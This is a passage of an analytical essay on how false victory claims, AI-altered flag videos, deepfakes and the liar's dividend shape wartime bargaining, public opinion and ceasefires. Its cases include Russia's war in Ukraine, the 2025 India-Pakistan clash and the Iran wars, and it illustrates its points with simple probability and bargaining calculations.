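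The political analyst Tatiana Stanovaya, whom Gunitsky cites, thinks bad intelligence is the smaller problem. In her view, Putin alone makes the decisions, and he has a fixed belief that the West is decaying, Ukraine is falling apart and Russia will win. The odds calculation used earlier shows how little an accurate map might change such a belief. Suppose Putin is 99% sure that Russia is the stronger side, then sees reliable evidence that is three times as likely if Russia is weaker. His odds fall from 99:1 to 33:1, so he is still 97% sure. Someone that certain does not need fake videos to keep fighting, and it would take a long series of defeats to change his mind.

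ISW also argues that the Russian leadership uses false claims deliberately. In its *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, January 16, 2026* (2026), it wrote that Russian commanders were presenting false information to influence American decisions about the peace negotiations. On 4 July, Putin's aide Yuri Ushakov said that Putin had used a call with Donald Trump to stress the capture of Kostyantynivka, and that Ukraine's European partners had a false view of the front. Exaggeration makes sense as a tactic if the aim is to persuade Washington that Ukraine will lose the land anyway and should give it up now.

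The tactic works only on people who cannot check. Ukraine knew where its own soldiers were, so the Abu Dhabi maps could not have changed its estimate of its chances. If American officials checked and sided with Ukraine, the claims did not persuade them either. Yet NV's *Putin plans to continue war against Ukraine until at least spring 2027* (2026) reports that on 14 November the United States asked Ukraine for the first time whether it would withdraw from the Donbas in return for NATO membership. Washington might have asked for reasons unrelated to the maps.

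Putin may be both misled and manipulative. He could believe that Russia is advancing steadily, know that particular claims are premature or inflated, and see no harm in using them because he expects them to come true. ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, May 16, 2026* leaves this open, saying that the top command may be "either unaware of or unwilling to admit" what is happening on the battlefield.

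### Other reasons to keep fighting

Gunitsky asks why Russia's demands grew as its position worsened. By his account, Russia wanted all of the Donbas, a veto on Ukraine joining NATO, limits on Ukraine's army and a new great-power settlement for Europe. Yet according to ISW's figures, Russia lost more land than it gained in four of the previous eight months. Putin's distorted view of the war is only one of Gunitsky's four explanations.

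Another is that Putin is playing for time. Liana Fix, an analyst whom Gunitsky cites, argues that widening the talks to European security lets Russia put off a ceasefire it does not want before winter. Russia is making more glide bombs and ballistic missiles while Ukraine runs short of interceptors, so the months ahead may favour Russia even if the ground war does not. Western intelligence supports this view. According to NV's summary of a New York Times report, Putin intends to fight at least until the end of winter, hoping to advance further or to break Ukrainian resistance with strikes on Kyiv.

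Peace may also be dangerous for Putin. Gunitsky applies the idea of gambling for resurrection and adds an economic reason: over four years, Russia has reorganised its economy around the war. Peace without a great victory would bring home hundreds of thousands of veterans, threaten the arms factories on which whole regions depend, and make people ask what the war was for. One Western intelligence service believes he must be able to declare victory to stay in power.

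Gunitsky thinks the most important reason is probably a fourth, that Putin expects to get more from the United States. Putin said that Witkoff had proposed adding European security to the talks. Washington had limited Ukraine's use of Starshield satellite terminals, and a Ukrainian official said that Witkoff and Kushner had threatened in October to cut off American intelligence. Putin also expected to meet Trump in China later in November, so he had little reason to make concessions in Abu Dhabi. Gunitsky argues that Putin's worldview, his reasons to stall and the domestic downsides of peace were years old, and only the American signals were new.

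That argument is weaker than it looks, because a constant motive can push demands up as losses mount, as it did in Goemans's account of Germany in the First World War. Russia's demands for Europe are also not new. In December 2021 it published draft treaties asking NATO to withdraw forces from eastern Europe. The gap between official claims and the truth may also have grown during 2026. Dara Massicot of the Carnegie Endowment told the Financial Times that it was still widening.

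Western governments disagree about Putin's motives even with spies and intercepts, so public sources are unlikely to settle the matter. But whether better information would help depends on which explanation is right.

| Explanation | Some of the evidence for it | Would an accurate map make Putin settle sooner? |
|---|---|---|
| False reports mislead him | Inflated maps, and orders that depend on them | Yes, unless he is certain of victory anyway |
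| He uses false claims to bargain | The call with Trump, the Abu Dhabi maps | No, but it might reduce American pressure on Ukraine |
| He is playing for time | Western intelligence, the wider agenda for talks | No |
| He fears the cost of peace at home | The war economy, his need to declare a victory | No |
| He expects more from Washington | American pressure on Ukraine | Only if it changed American policy |

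Nearly all the evidence about what Russian leaders believe is second-hand, and most of it comes from Ukrainian or Western sources. The Financial Times relied on anonymous people familiar with the Kremlin. ISW infers beliefs from public statements. Many news reports about the fake videos repeat ISW's count of 35, so they do not confirm it independently. The pro-war bloggers are useful because they want Russia to win, so they have less reason to invent its failures. But some have long-running quarrels with the defence ministry, and none is likely to know what Gerasimov tells Putin in private.

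### What synthetic video added

Russia was falsely claiming victories well before the AI-altered flag videos appeared. ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 22, 2025* (2025) describes repeated Russian claims to have taken Kupyansk while Ukrainian forces were pushing the Russians back. By the middle of May 2026, Russia's top command had been giving a highly inaccurate account of the war for five months. ISW saw its first AI-altered flag video four weeks later. Russia would almost certainly have kept exaggerating without AI.

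Russian soldiers had also been staging flag videos with real footage since at least September 2025. A few men would slip into a village that Ukraine held, show a flag to a drone camera and try to get out. Ukraine's National Guard said that Russian soldiers did this in pairs in villages around Dobropillya, and that its troops then killed them. These videos were misleading about who held the village, but they proved that Russian soldiers had reached it.

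An AI-altered video does not prove even that. Suppose a unit that holds a village can film a flag there nine times in ten, and a unit that does not hold it can sneak men in to film one three times in ten. The video then has a likelihood ratio of 3, so a general who had thought the two cases equally likely would put the chance that the unit holds the village at 75%. If AI lets the second unit produce an equally convincing video nine times in ten, the ratio falls to 1 and the video should not change his estimate. If he doesn't know about the fakes, he will still put the chance at 75% when only half the videos come from units that hold the village.

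AI also let units claim places their soldiers could not reach, such as the villages 10 kilometres beyond the front, and it helped to hide retreats. ISW estimates that Ukraine retook about 627 square kilometres in one part of the south-east between late January and 12 August. On 14 August, a Russian source posted footage that seemed to show Russian soldiers still holding several of the retaken villages. Detection software flagged, with high confidence, scenes from six places as AI-altered. A unit that has lost a village cannot easily stage a real flag video there, although Russian sources have also used old footage to hide losses.

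The fake videos probably still have only a small effect on Putin's beliefs. Officers had already lied successfully with maps and written reports, and a commander whose superior wants good news does not need a convincing video. The fakes were often so crude that bloggers laughed at them, and an army with drones can check a village for itself. A general who accepts a flag video without checking may care more about having something to show his own superior than about whether it is true.

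The fakes could even improve what commanders know, if commanders stop accepting flag videos and demand better proof. The reported dismissals are a small sign of this. Faking a flag-raising also puts fewer soldiers at risk than carrying out a real one. However, ISW found that suspected fakes were increasingly able to get past commercial detection software, and it expects Russian sources to move on to faking satellite images, which commanders might otherwise use to check a unit's claims.

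The fabrications have continued despite publicity. *Russian forces keep faking sweeping advances with AI* (Katola, 2026) reports that a Russian blogger posted a clip of a supposed artillery strike in the town of Druzhkivka on 15 November, six days after the Financial Times report, and that ISW cited the clip as AI-doctored. Massicot says the Kremlin faces no pressure at home to withdraw false claims or publish accurate figures.

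## Public beliefs and the political price of stopping

A government that leaves false reports of its victories uncorrected may regret it when it wants to stop fighting. Even a leader who judges the war correctly may be unable to sign a reasonable settlement if his public expects to win.

### A penalty for disappointing the public

Suppose A and B agree that each has an even chance of winning and that each would lose the equivalent of 0.1 of the prize by fighting on. A would accept any share above 0.4, and B would concede up to 0.6. Now suppose false reports have convinced A's public that the war should bring A at least 0.7. If A's leader settles for less or loses the war, the public removes him from office, which is as bad for him as losing a share k of the prize.

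Under the earlier formula for leaders who fear punishment, he needs an extra p × k to sign, or 0.5 × k here. If k is 0.3, he demands 0.55, and a deal is still possible. If k is 0.5, he demands 0.65, which is more than B will give.

The punishment can prevent a deal only if A's public expects more than B would ever concede. Otherwise A's leader could sign a deal that gives the public what it expects and escape punishment. The punishment must also be large enough that p × k exceeds a + b, the combined costs of fighting on. If both publics expect too much, both leaders hold out for more, and a punishment of just over 0.2 for each leader prevents a deal.

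| Case | Least A's leader will take | Most B's leader will give | Is there a deal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 0.40 | 0.60 | Yes |
| A's public expects 0.7, and its leader faces k = 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.60 | Yes |
| A's public expects 0.7, and its leader faces k = 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.60 | No |
| Both publics expect 0.7, and both leaders face k = 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.45 | No |

These cases assume all-or-nothing punishment. Suppose the public instead punishes in proportion, so that each 0.1 of the prize by which the leader falls short of its expectations hurts him as much as losing another 0.1. If A's public expects 0.7, its leader will now accept 0.375, slightly less than he would with no punishment. Total defeat would leave him 0.7 short, and fear of that makes him more willing to settle. False victories are therefore most likely to block a settlement when the public draws a sharp line between success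 and failure.

### Do people follow the battlefield or their leaders?

Most research on public support for war concerns the United States. In *Success Matters*, a study of American opinion on the Iraq war, Reifler, Gelpi and Feaver (2006) found that people's tolerance of military deaths depends on whether they think the war is right and whether they expect it to succeed. The effect of each belief depends on the other, but expected success matters more. By this account, false reports of victory would make the public more willing to continue the war.

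The same research gives less reason to think that such reports would lead voters to punish a leader for stopping. In a related study of the 2004 presidential election, Gelpi, Feaver and Reifler found that people who expected success were again more tolerant of casualties, but that views on whether the war had been right mattered more to how people voted. Elections are the main way Americans punish a president, so k may depend more on whether voters think the war was just than on whether they expect it to succeed. If so, invented atrocities could make compromise with the enemy seem wrong and so raise k more than invented victories would.

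Using polls from the Second World War and Iraq, the political scientist Adam Berinsky argued in 2007 that Americans mostly follow politicians they trust when judging a war, rather than looking at its results. The public supports a war when the parties agree about it and splits along party lines when they don't. In a 2004 survey, he told some respondents the correct number of Americans who had died in Iraq, and this made almost no difference to their support for the war.

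These findings may be compatible if most people learn from politicians whether a war is succeeding. In that case, anonymous AI-made clips should have little effect unless politicians repeat them or disagree about what is happening. A president's announcement of victory would have a far larger effect.

### Russian opinion under a controlled press

Russians have become less confident that the war is going well, even though the state controls television and prosecutes critics of the war, and Russian leaders have gone on announcing captured towns. The Levada Center, a Russian pollster that the government has labelled a foreign agent, regularly interviews about 1,600 people in their homes. The share who said the war was going successfully fell from 69% in July 2025 to 50% a year later, the lowest figure since the invasion, according to *Russians have begun to rate the course of the war against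 Ukraine* (2026), a news summary of the poll. In the later poll, 28% said it was going badly.

CSIS's *Russian Attitudes Are Shifting as the War's Effects Come Home*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, suggests that economic conditions influence Russian opinion more than military events do. In 2026 Ukrainian drone strikes on refineries caused petrol shortages, and drivers recorded the queues on shared online maps. Official media can deny a defeat at the front more easily than an empty petrol station. Propaganda still shaped beliefs about more distant events, and some Muscovites would not believe reports of an explosion at a refinery in their own city.

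The polls show little sign that this loss of confidence has made Russians more flexible, as it should have if expecting victory were the main reason they reject a compromise.

| Levada question | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The war is going successfully | 69% (July) | 50% (July) |
| Support the actions of Russian forces | 78% (September) | 69% (October) |
| Russia should move to peace talks now | 62% (September) | 65% (October) |
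| Would support Putin if he ended the war and returned annexed land | 33% (September) | About a third (September) |

The last row comes from an experiment in Levada Center's *Ukraine conflict* (2025), which randomly divided 1,610 people into two groups. Interviewers asked one group whether it would support a decision by Putin to end the conflict "this week", and 80% said yes. They asked the other group the same question with the added condition that Russia return the annexed territories, and 33% said yes. With about 800 people in each group, chance could explain a difference of only four or five points, so the condition clearly reduced support. Levada Center's *Конфликт с Украиной в сентябре 2026 года* (2026) reports much the same result a year later.

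The public penalty therefore seems to depend on the terms, and to rise sharply if Russia gives up land. Stopping at the current front would probably lose Putin little public support. Re: Russia's *Peace in Exchange for Territory* (2025) cites a telephone survey by another pollster, ExtremeScan, in which 57% accepted a border along the line of contact and 19% rejected it. In the same survey, 45% said Russia had largely achieved its goals, so many Russians might already accept a declaration of victory.

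Many Russians would also accept whatever Putin decided. Re: Russia estimates that 15–20% of those surveyed want the war to continue but would agree to end it if Putin proposed that. In focus groups that the Carnegie Endowment described in 2023, many supporters of peace said they would leave the matter to "the top brass". Similarly, Denis Volkov of the Levada Center said in The Moscow Times' *More Russians Favor Peace Talks With Ukraine Than Ever, But It's Complicated* (2025) that using nuclear weapons might become more acceptable the longer the discussion went on and the more arguments people heard "at the highest level". This evidence fits Berinsky's view better than the idea that the public holds leaders to its own expectations.

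Analysts disagree about how far to trust such polls. CSIS cites studies that found no major distortions and says hidden opposition is unlikely to inflate support by more than several percentage points. Re: Russia is more cautious, because the authorities could treat support for returning the land as a crime and loyal Russians are probably more willing to take part. Fear would lower the 33% figure much more than the 80% figure, so the real gap may be smaller.

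It is also hard to tell how much television shapes these opinions. In the Levada Center's *Конфликт с Украиной в октябре 2026 года* (2026), 79% of people who trusted television supported the army's actions, compared with 49% of those who got information from YouTube channels. But people who already support the war may choose television, and older Russians are more likely both to support the war and to follow it closely. The YouTube group is also small, which may explain why its figure rose nine points in a month.

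The controlled press may do more to reduce the political risk of continuing a war than to increase the risk of stopping, because a leader whom few people hold responsible for a long war has little to fear from continuing it. In July 2026, only 10% of Russians blamed Russia for the lack of a settlement, while 32% blamed Europe, 20% blamed Ukraine and 19% blamed the United States.

False reports of captured towns could still make Russians less willing to accept a settlement. To someone who believes that Russia holds Dobropillya, a ceasefire on the real front line would look less like the deal that 80% supported and more like the one that only 33% supported. The effect would be largest for towns whose capture Putin announced himself. No published poll of Russians has covered this.

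### When both sides can claim to have won

A false story can also make a deal possible. A's and B's actual shares must add up to the whole prize, but each public can believe that its own side got most of it.

Suppose both publics expect 0.7 and both leaders face k = 0.5, so each demands at least 0.65 and no deal exists. Now suppose each leader has an even chance of convincing his public that whatever he signs is a victory. His expected punishment for signing falls to 0.25, the same as for fighting on, so the two cancel out. A will again accept as little as 0.4, and B will concede up to 0.6. A deal exists as long as each leader has at least a 30% chance of convincing his public.

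*Information Disorder and Global Politics* (Morse and Pratt 2025) gives a reason to expect such stories to work more often. Morse and Pratt argue that people who get their news from social media feeds full of false and fragmented reports find it harder to judge what their government has done, and so harder to punish it. They expect this to weaken democracies more than autocracies, which already control much of what their citizens learn. They present this loss of accountability as a danger, but a leader who fears voters less can also sign a compromise more easily.

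Even peacemaking can suffer when voters will not punish a leader for backing down. The enemy can then infer less from his public promises and threats about what he will do, and has to gauge his resolve in some other way, possibly by fighting.

In two short wars in 2025, leaders used claims of victory to stop fighting. The first followed the killing of 26 people, most of them tourists, by gunmen near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir on 22 April. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India struck nine sites that it called terrorist camps, and Pakistan said it had shot down five Indian jets, a figure it later raised to six. The two countries exchanged drones and missiles and hit each other's air bases, and on 10 May they agreed to stop.

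False reports spread on both sides during the fighting. Indian television channels falsely announced that India's navy had attacked the Pakistani port of Karachi. Several Indian outlets carried an AI-altered video in which Pakistan's military spokesman seemed to admit losing two jets. Pakistani accounts passed off scenes from the video game Arma 3 as real combat. On 15 May, five days after the ceasefire, Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, praised his country's air force in the Senate by citing a British newspaper's front page that turned out to be fake.

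Both governments then claimed success. India said it had killed more than 100 militants and refused to say whether it had lost any aircraft. Pakistan celebrated a historic victory and promoted its army chief to field marshal. India's top general, Anil Chauhan, did not acknowledge until 31 May, three weeks after the fighting had stopped, that India had lost jets, and he rejected Pakistan's figure of six. In August India's air chief said his forces had shot down five Pakistani fighters and a larger aircraft. Pakistan denied this.

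India's silence about its losses probably made it easier for the country to stop fighting. An admission on 7 May would have given Pakistan's claims official support and made it harder for Prime Minister Narendra Modi to stop without another strike. False reports of Indian victories were less helpful. Viewers who had heard that Karachi was burning had reason to ask why India was stopping, and after India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, announced the ceasefire, he received so much online abuse that he locked his X account. Neither the silence nor the false reports explain the timing of the ceasefire well. American officials were pressing both countries to stop, and the two nuclear powers' strikes on each other's air bases gave both governments a strong reason to do so.

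The other war began on 13 June 2025, when Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites and military leaders. American aircraft bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. The next day Iran gave warning and then fired missiles at Al Udeid, an American air base in Qatar, killing nobody. President Donald Trump called the response weak, thanked Iran for the notice and announced a ceasefire, which took hold on 24 June.

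| Government | What it told its public | Evidence against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | It had removed the nuclear and missile threats | Iran was still firing missiles on the last day |
| Iran | It had beaten Israel and slapped America in the face | It had lost senior commanders and much of its air defence |
| United States | It had obliterated the nuclear sites | An early American intelligence assessment put the delay to Iran's programme at months |

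Iran's strike on Al Udeid let its leaders say they had answered the Americans, and their advance warning suggests they wanted the exchange to end there. AI-made videos of destruction in Israel may have made this claim more believable at home, but Iran's leaders could have made it without them, because the missiles fired at Al Udeid were real and state television reported the launch.

The claims of victory helped to end the fighting but settled little between the two sides, who did not agree on what remained of Iran's nuclear programme. Eight months later, on 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked again. The new war probably had other causes as well. But if two governments have agreed only on public stories, each keeps its own estimate of the other's strength, and the dispute that started the war remains.

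In both cases the terms only required both sides to stop shooting. No town changed hands, so neither public could check on a map who had won. A vague victory would be harder to sustain in Ukraine, where Russia has claimed particular towns.

### Content meant to break the will to fight

Some wartime fakes are meant to make the other side's public give up. In August 2026, pro-Kremlin Telegram channels circulated AI-generated clips in which two Ukrainian lawmakers seemed to call for surrender and peace talks. NewsGuard counted about 130,000 views in two weeks, according to gen-ai.news' *Pro-Kremlin deepfakes put surrender rhetoric in the mouths of Ukrainian lawmakers* (2026). Even if each view came from a different Ukrainian, the clips reached fewer than one in 200 people in the country. Many viewers were probably Russian, since the clips circulated on pro-Kremlin channels.

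Such a campaign could shorten a war by making people weary, even without changing their view of who was winning. Suppose the clips made B's public so weary that fighting on cost B 0.3 of the prize instead of 0.1. B would then concede up to 0.8, which would make a deal easier to reach, but on terms that suited the attacker. If the clips instead persuaded only A's leader, and he raised his estimate of A's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.75, he would demand 0.65, while B would still concede only 0.6.

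The best-known attempt to use a deepfake to make a country surrender failed. On 16 March 2022, three weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion began, hackers put a false message on a Ukrainian television news ticker telling people to lay down their weapons, and a deepfake of President Volodymyr Zelensky with a similar message appeared the same day. DFRLab's *Russian War Report* (2022) describes how Zelensky answered the ticker message with a short video. The Decoder's *Possible Zelenskyy deepfake ridiculous yet historical* concluded that the fake did no damage, mainly because it was badly made, and warned that a better one might do some.

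Later fakes have impersonated people less prominent than the president, whom viewers know less well and who may take longer to respond. Detector Media, a Ukrainian monitoring group, examined a deepfake of Rostyslav Shurma, a former presidential official, in which his face did not match his voice and Russian phrases kept appearing in his Ukrainian. Euromaidan Press' *Russia is building fake Ukrainians* (2026) reports that a video from early May 2026 told Ukrainians that their soldiers were dying so that politicians could buy villas. It had 900,000 views, about seven times as many as the lawmaker clips. The video attacked the reasons for fighting without asking anyone to surrender. This may be more effective, given how much the belief that a war is right mattered in the American studies.

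Other clips target Ukraine's supporters. According to Interfax-Ukraine's *Center for Countering Disinformation* (2026), fake videos in February 2026 showed Hollywood actors demanding that Ukraine be pressured to accept peace on Russia's terms. Voters abroad cannot see the front, and their governments supply the weapons Ukraine needs to have a chance of winning.

There is no sign that this content had broken Ukrainian morale by the summer of 2026. *Five Years into the War, Ukraine Is Showing Grittiness* (Hale, Dembitskyi and Alexseev, 2026) reported in July that Ukrainians' confidence in the war was recovering, after at least eight months of synthetic videos of weeping and surrendering soldiers. But the fighting had also been going better for Ukraine, and confidence might have recovered faster without the videos.

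Fake calls for surrender may even make compromise harder. A Ukrainian politician who thinks his country should accept a ceasefire now sounds like the clips Russia circulates, so his opponents can more easily call him a Russian mouthpiece. That makes it politically riskier to propose peace, so a propagandist who wanted a quick settlement would have reason not to spread such clips.

### Who controls the story, and who wants to stop

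Whether false beliefs at home prolong a war depends largely on whether the leader wants to end it and whether he can shape what the public believes.

| | The leader wants to stop | The leader wants to go on |
|---|---|---|
| **The government controls the story** | It can present a compromise as a victory, which shortens the war | It can hide losses and announce successes, which prolongs the war |
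| **Others control the story** | Invented victories can make a compromise look like betrayal, which prolongs the war | Bad news, true or false, can build pressure to stop, which shortens the war |

Iran in June 2025 fits the top left of the table, and Russia in 2026 seems to fit the top right. Polls suggest that about four in five Russians would support Putin if he stopped at the current front, but he has not done so. Public expectations are therefore unlikely to be what keeps him fighting. Hawks who think he is too cautious might still threaten him. CSIS estimates that they make up about 15% of Russians, and some have weapons and military experience.

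Generative AI probably weakens governments' control over how a war is portrayed, because it lets strangers, enemies and people paid by the view publish convincing footage. This could hurt a leader who wants to stop fighting, since he did not choose what the footage leads people to expect. It could equally hurt one who wants to continue, if his people start to believe in defeats that he denies. Governments that can block foreign platforms and fill their own television channels with synthetic footage may lose little control, and could even gain some.

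Leaders also limit their options through their public statements, as Armenia's did in 2020 by insisting that the army was holding. By contrast, India refused to discuss its aircraft losses in May 2025, so it had no denial to withdraw when it later admitted them.

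## Doubted evidence, forged messages and ceasefires

Even if nobody believes a fake, a government that knows fakes are common may hesitate over a genuine offer, or over a genuine report that its enemy has broken a ceasefire.

Such doubt can make an answer much less informative. In Slantchev's example, a refused offer raises one side's estimate of the probability that its opponent is very strong from 10% to 100%, because any weaker opponent would have accepted. If a forger replaced one in five acceptances with a refusal, a refusal would raise the estimate only to 36%, and the side that made the offer might fight another battle against an opponent that had agreed to its terms. An opponent that had accepted would repeat its answer by another route, so the forger succeeds only if every route between the two sides is open to doubt.

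### The liar's dividend

In 2018, law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit of passing off true evidence as fake. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, mention a case from Gabon, where a claim that a video showing the president in good health was a deepfake helped provoke a failed coup.

They also ran five experiments between February 2021 and November 2022 to test how well the tactic works. The 15,287 participants, all American adults, read or watched a video of a real story about a former politician who had made an embarrassing or insensitive remark. In most of the experiments, some participants then saw a reply in which the politician falsely called the evidence misleading or a deepfake, and the rest saw no reply. One version of the reply stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and the other blamed the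 politician's opponents.

Both replies raised support for the politician among people who had read the story, by about 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much answers vary). In the first experiment, the share who opposed the politician fell from 44% to about 33%. Even supporters of the other party became somewhat more favourable.

Video was much harder to dismiss. Only one of four tests with video found a gain for the politician, who blamed opponents just after the November 2022 elections and gained 0.14 standard deviations. Party loyalties may have been stronger then, and the share of people who had never heard of deepfakes had fallen from 22% to 8% in under two years. The experiments ended before anyone could make a realistic clip from a written prompt, so real video may be easier to dismiss now.

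Other results suggest that the liar's dividend is modest. In one experiment, a fact-check shown after the false claim removed the politician's gain, which was already small. In another, calling the story fake worked better than apologising but not clearly better than denying it. Governments denied massacres long before deepfakes existed, and a plain denial may still work almost as well as calling the evidence fake.

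### Disputed evidence in the Iran war

After the missile strike on the school in Minab on 28 February, people disputed both the evidence and who was responsible. Airwars, an organisation that records civilian deaths in war, has identified at least 157 victims by name.

*Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*, a Carnegie Endowment study by Alimardani and Rigot (2026), describes the response to a photograph that Iran's foreign minister posted of rows of small, newly dug graves. Some opponents of the Iranian government living abroad called it AI-generated, but investigators confirmed that it was authentic. The government had long dismissed evidence of its own violence as foreign fabrication, so its critics had reason to distrust it even when it was telling the truth.

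Other people accepted that the footage was real but said it was filmed elsewhere. A viral post on X said the video of the ruined school came from a 2014 attack in Peshawar, Pakistan, and Grok made the same mistake. DW's *Fact check* (2026) confirmed on 4 March that the video was genuine.

Israel denied carrying out the strike, and on 7 March President Trump blamed Iran, whose weapons he called inaccurate. But NPR's *Video appears to show U.S. cruise missile striking Iranian school compound* (2026) traced a video to a building site across the street, and the missile it showed did not look like any known Iranian design. Ramirez Uribe and Tuquero (2026) reported that the evidence pointed to a Tomahawk, which only the United States had in this war. By 12 March a preliminary American assessment had found the United States at fault and the military had opened a formal investigation, according to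 Michigan Public (2026).

The New York Times (2026) reported that Trump's attempts to avoid blame had already complicated the inquiry. In July, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) published an Associated Press report in which an American official said the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit. By September, the administration had still not accepted blame directly or published its findings.

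Alimardani and Rigot argue that a false accusation of fakery can work even if checking disproves it, because it only has to create "an interval of doubt". At Minab, doubt about whether the footage was real lasted a few days, and journalists had strong evidence of who fired the missile in less than two weeks. The official silence lasted for months and had nothing to do with AI. Trump accepted that a missile had hit the school and blamed someone else, but he did not call the footage fake.

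Such doubts could prolong a war by reducing the political damage that civilian deaths do to the government responsible. In the bargaining formula, a government that expects less anger at home loses less by fighting on, so it demands more to stop. The effect was probably small in this case, because American officials told reporters within two weeks that their own side had probably fired the missile.

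Some people also used fabricated or flawed analysis to claim that real photographs were fake. anlen and Alimardani (2026), in *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War*, describe photographs of a strike on Niloofar Square in Tehran on 1 March. A user on X posted coloured "heatmaps" that supposedly showed the photographs were AI-made, but experts thought the heatmaps were themselves fabricated. Another photographer had photographed the same scene seconds later from a different position. On 9 March, an account on X declared that a New York Times photograph of a crowd in Tehran was fabricated. The claim was based on a screenshot of an Instagram post instead of the original file, and screenshots contain distortions of their own. The thread had more than 600,000 views.

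Cai (2026) reported for Reuters that Trump accused Iran on 15 March of using AI as a "disinformation weapon" to misrepresent its successes and support. According to The Express Tribune's *Trump accuses Iran of using AI to spread disinformation*, he also said that images of 250,000 people at a rally for Mojtaba Khamenei, Iran's newly named supreme leader, were AI-generated. Some of his complaints were justified. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, notes that he and his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had spoken of fake footage of the aircraft carrier Abraham Lincoln on fire. People believe false accusations of fakery more easily when some of the accusations are true.

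A large rally is evidence that a government can survive and keep fighting. An American president who really thought such crowds were fake would underestimate how long Iran would hold out. Air strikes would do little to correct that mistake, since they reveal more about Iran's defences than about its public support. But American intelligence agencies have other ways to judge the size of a crowd in Tehran, and Trump may have made the claim only for its effect on the public.

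### Forged statements by leaders

The crude March 2022 deepfake of Zelensky calling for surrender would probably have failed even if it had been perfect. The Ukrainian government had warned two weeks earlier that Russia might release such a video, and Zelensky could answer at once through accounts that Ukrainians already followed. Soldiers also take orders from their commanders, so a unit that saw the clip could ask them whether it was real.

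Later forgeries failed for similar reasons. In June 2023, hackers broadcast a fake address by Vladimir Putin on television and radio stations in Russian regions near Ukraine. It announced a Ukrainian invasion, martial law and a general mobilisation, but the Kremlin quickly said the stations had been hacked.

Forgers have also approached officials privately, and a false message sent this way could do more damage to diplomacy. In September 2024, someone who looked and sounded like Ukraine's former foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, joined a video call with the American senator Ben Cardin. Cardin became suspicious when the caller pressed him about firing long-range missiles into Russia, and his staff ended the call. In June 2025, an impostor used an AI imitation of Secretary of State Marco Rubio's voice to contact three foreign ministers and two American politicians on the messaging app Signal.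 American officials said the attempt failed.

Governments that talk regularly can guard against forged messages by checking important messages through a channel they already trust. When India and Pakistan stopped fighting on 10 May 2025, senior officers of the two armies agreed to it over a telephone line the armies had long used for routine calls. Fake videos had deceived television channels that week, but they gave the officers no reason to doubt who was on the line.

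Denials do not always work. In May 2017, hackers posted invented remarks by the emir of Qatar on the website of the state news agency. Qatar said the remarks were false, but Saudi and Emirati media kept reporting them, and on 5 June Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and Egypt cut off relations. The four countries had older quarrels with Qatar, so the remarks may only have given them an excuse. Officials can also react to a false report before checking it. In December 2016, after a website published an invented Israeli nuclear threat, Pakistan's defence minister publicly reminded Israel that Pakistan was a nuclear power too. The Israeli defence ministry replied that the report was fictitious, and the exchange went no further.

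A quick denial also works only if people believe it. Zelensky could disprove a fake video with a real one in 2022, but during the 2026 war Grok called real videos of Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, deepfakes. Brookings, an American think tank, reports that this fuelled rumours about where he was. Mojtaba Khamenei had not appeared in public by July 2026 and was believed to be in hiding after being hurt at the start of the war. If someone forged a statement in his name, he could not easily disprove it by appearing on television, so other governments would have to ask Iranian officials or mediators whether it was real.

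Repeated forgeries can also make people ignore genuine orders. The Japanese lieutenant Hiroo Onoda kept fighting on the Philippine island of Lubang for 29 years after Japan surrendered, because he thought the leaflets and newspapers announcing the surrender were enemy tricks. He gave up in 1974, when his former commanding officer came to the island and ordered him to. A modern unit that has learned to ignore fake calls to surrender might be slow to obey a real ceasefire, though few units are cut off from their commanders for long.

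Alimardani and Rigot describe a similar problem among civilians. During the war of June 2025, many Iranians distrusted Israeli warnings to leave parts of Tehran, because they trusted neither government and because AI-generated alerts and forged official messages were also circulating. Until they saw the damage themselves, some also assumed their own government was exaggerating the number of deaths.

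### How a forged breach could matter

Outside observers can help each side judge whether the other is honouring a ceasefire. From 2014 until Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, unarmed monitors from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe patrolled eastern Ukraine, flew drones, watched through cameras and counted explosions. They published what they recorded but generally did not say who was to blame.

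Assigning blame for a shelling is harder than confirming that it happened, because monitors have to work out who fired and whether a senior commander gave the order. A fake video of shelling is easy to expose if monitors can visit the place and find no crater. A forged recording in which a cloned voice orders an attack would be harder to disprove, because an order leaves no trace on the ground.

Suppose B thinks there is a 10% chance that A will break the ceasefire in a given month. If A breaks it, there is a 90% chance that video of the attack appears, and if A does not, there is a 1% chance that a convincing fake appears. Seeing a video then raises B's estimate that A has broken the ceasefire from 10% to 91%. If the chance of a convincing fake is 10% instead, the estimate rises only to 50%.

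If B does not know how common the forgeries are, it may retaliate by mistake. Over six months in which A keeps to the ceasefire, the chance of this happening at least once rises from 6% to 47%. If B does know, it will be reluctant to act on a video alone. A can then break the ceasefire more safely, because it can call the real footage fake. B can recover most of its lost confidence by finding independent evidence. A radar record that is ten times as likely to exist if A attacked as if it did not would raise B's estimate of the probability of an attack from 50% to 91%.

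Governments were faking enemy attacks well before AI. On 26 November 1939, shells hit the Soviet border village of Mainila. The Soviet Union blamed Finland, rejected its proposal for a joint investigation, renounced the two countries' non-aggression treaty and invaded on 30 November. Most historians think Soviet forces fired the shells. In February 2022, days before Russia's full-scale invasion, Russian-backed authorities in eastern Ukraine released videos of supposed Ukrainian sabotage and of an emergency evacuation. Metadata showed that they had recorded some of the footage days before the events it was meant to depict.

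In both cases, the side behind the forgery was preparing to attack and wanted an excuse, so exposing the forgery could not have kept the peace. The Finnish government was not misled, since it could ask its own gunners whether they had fired. AI makes such an excuse easier to produce, but a government that has decided to resume a war can usually find one without it.

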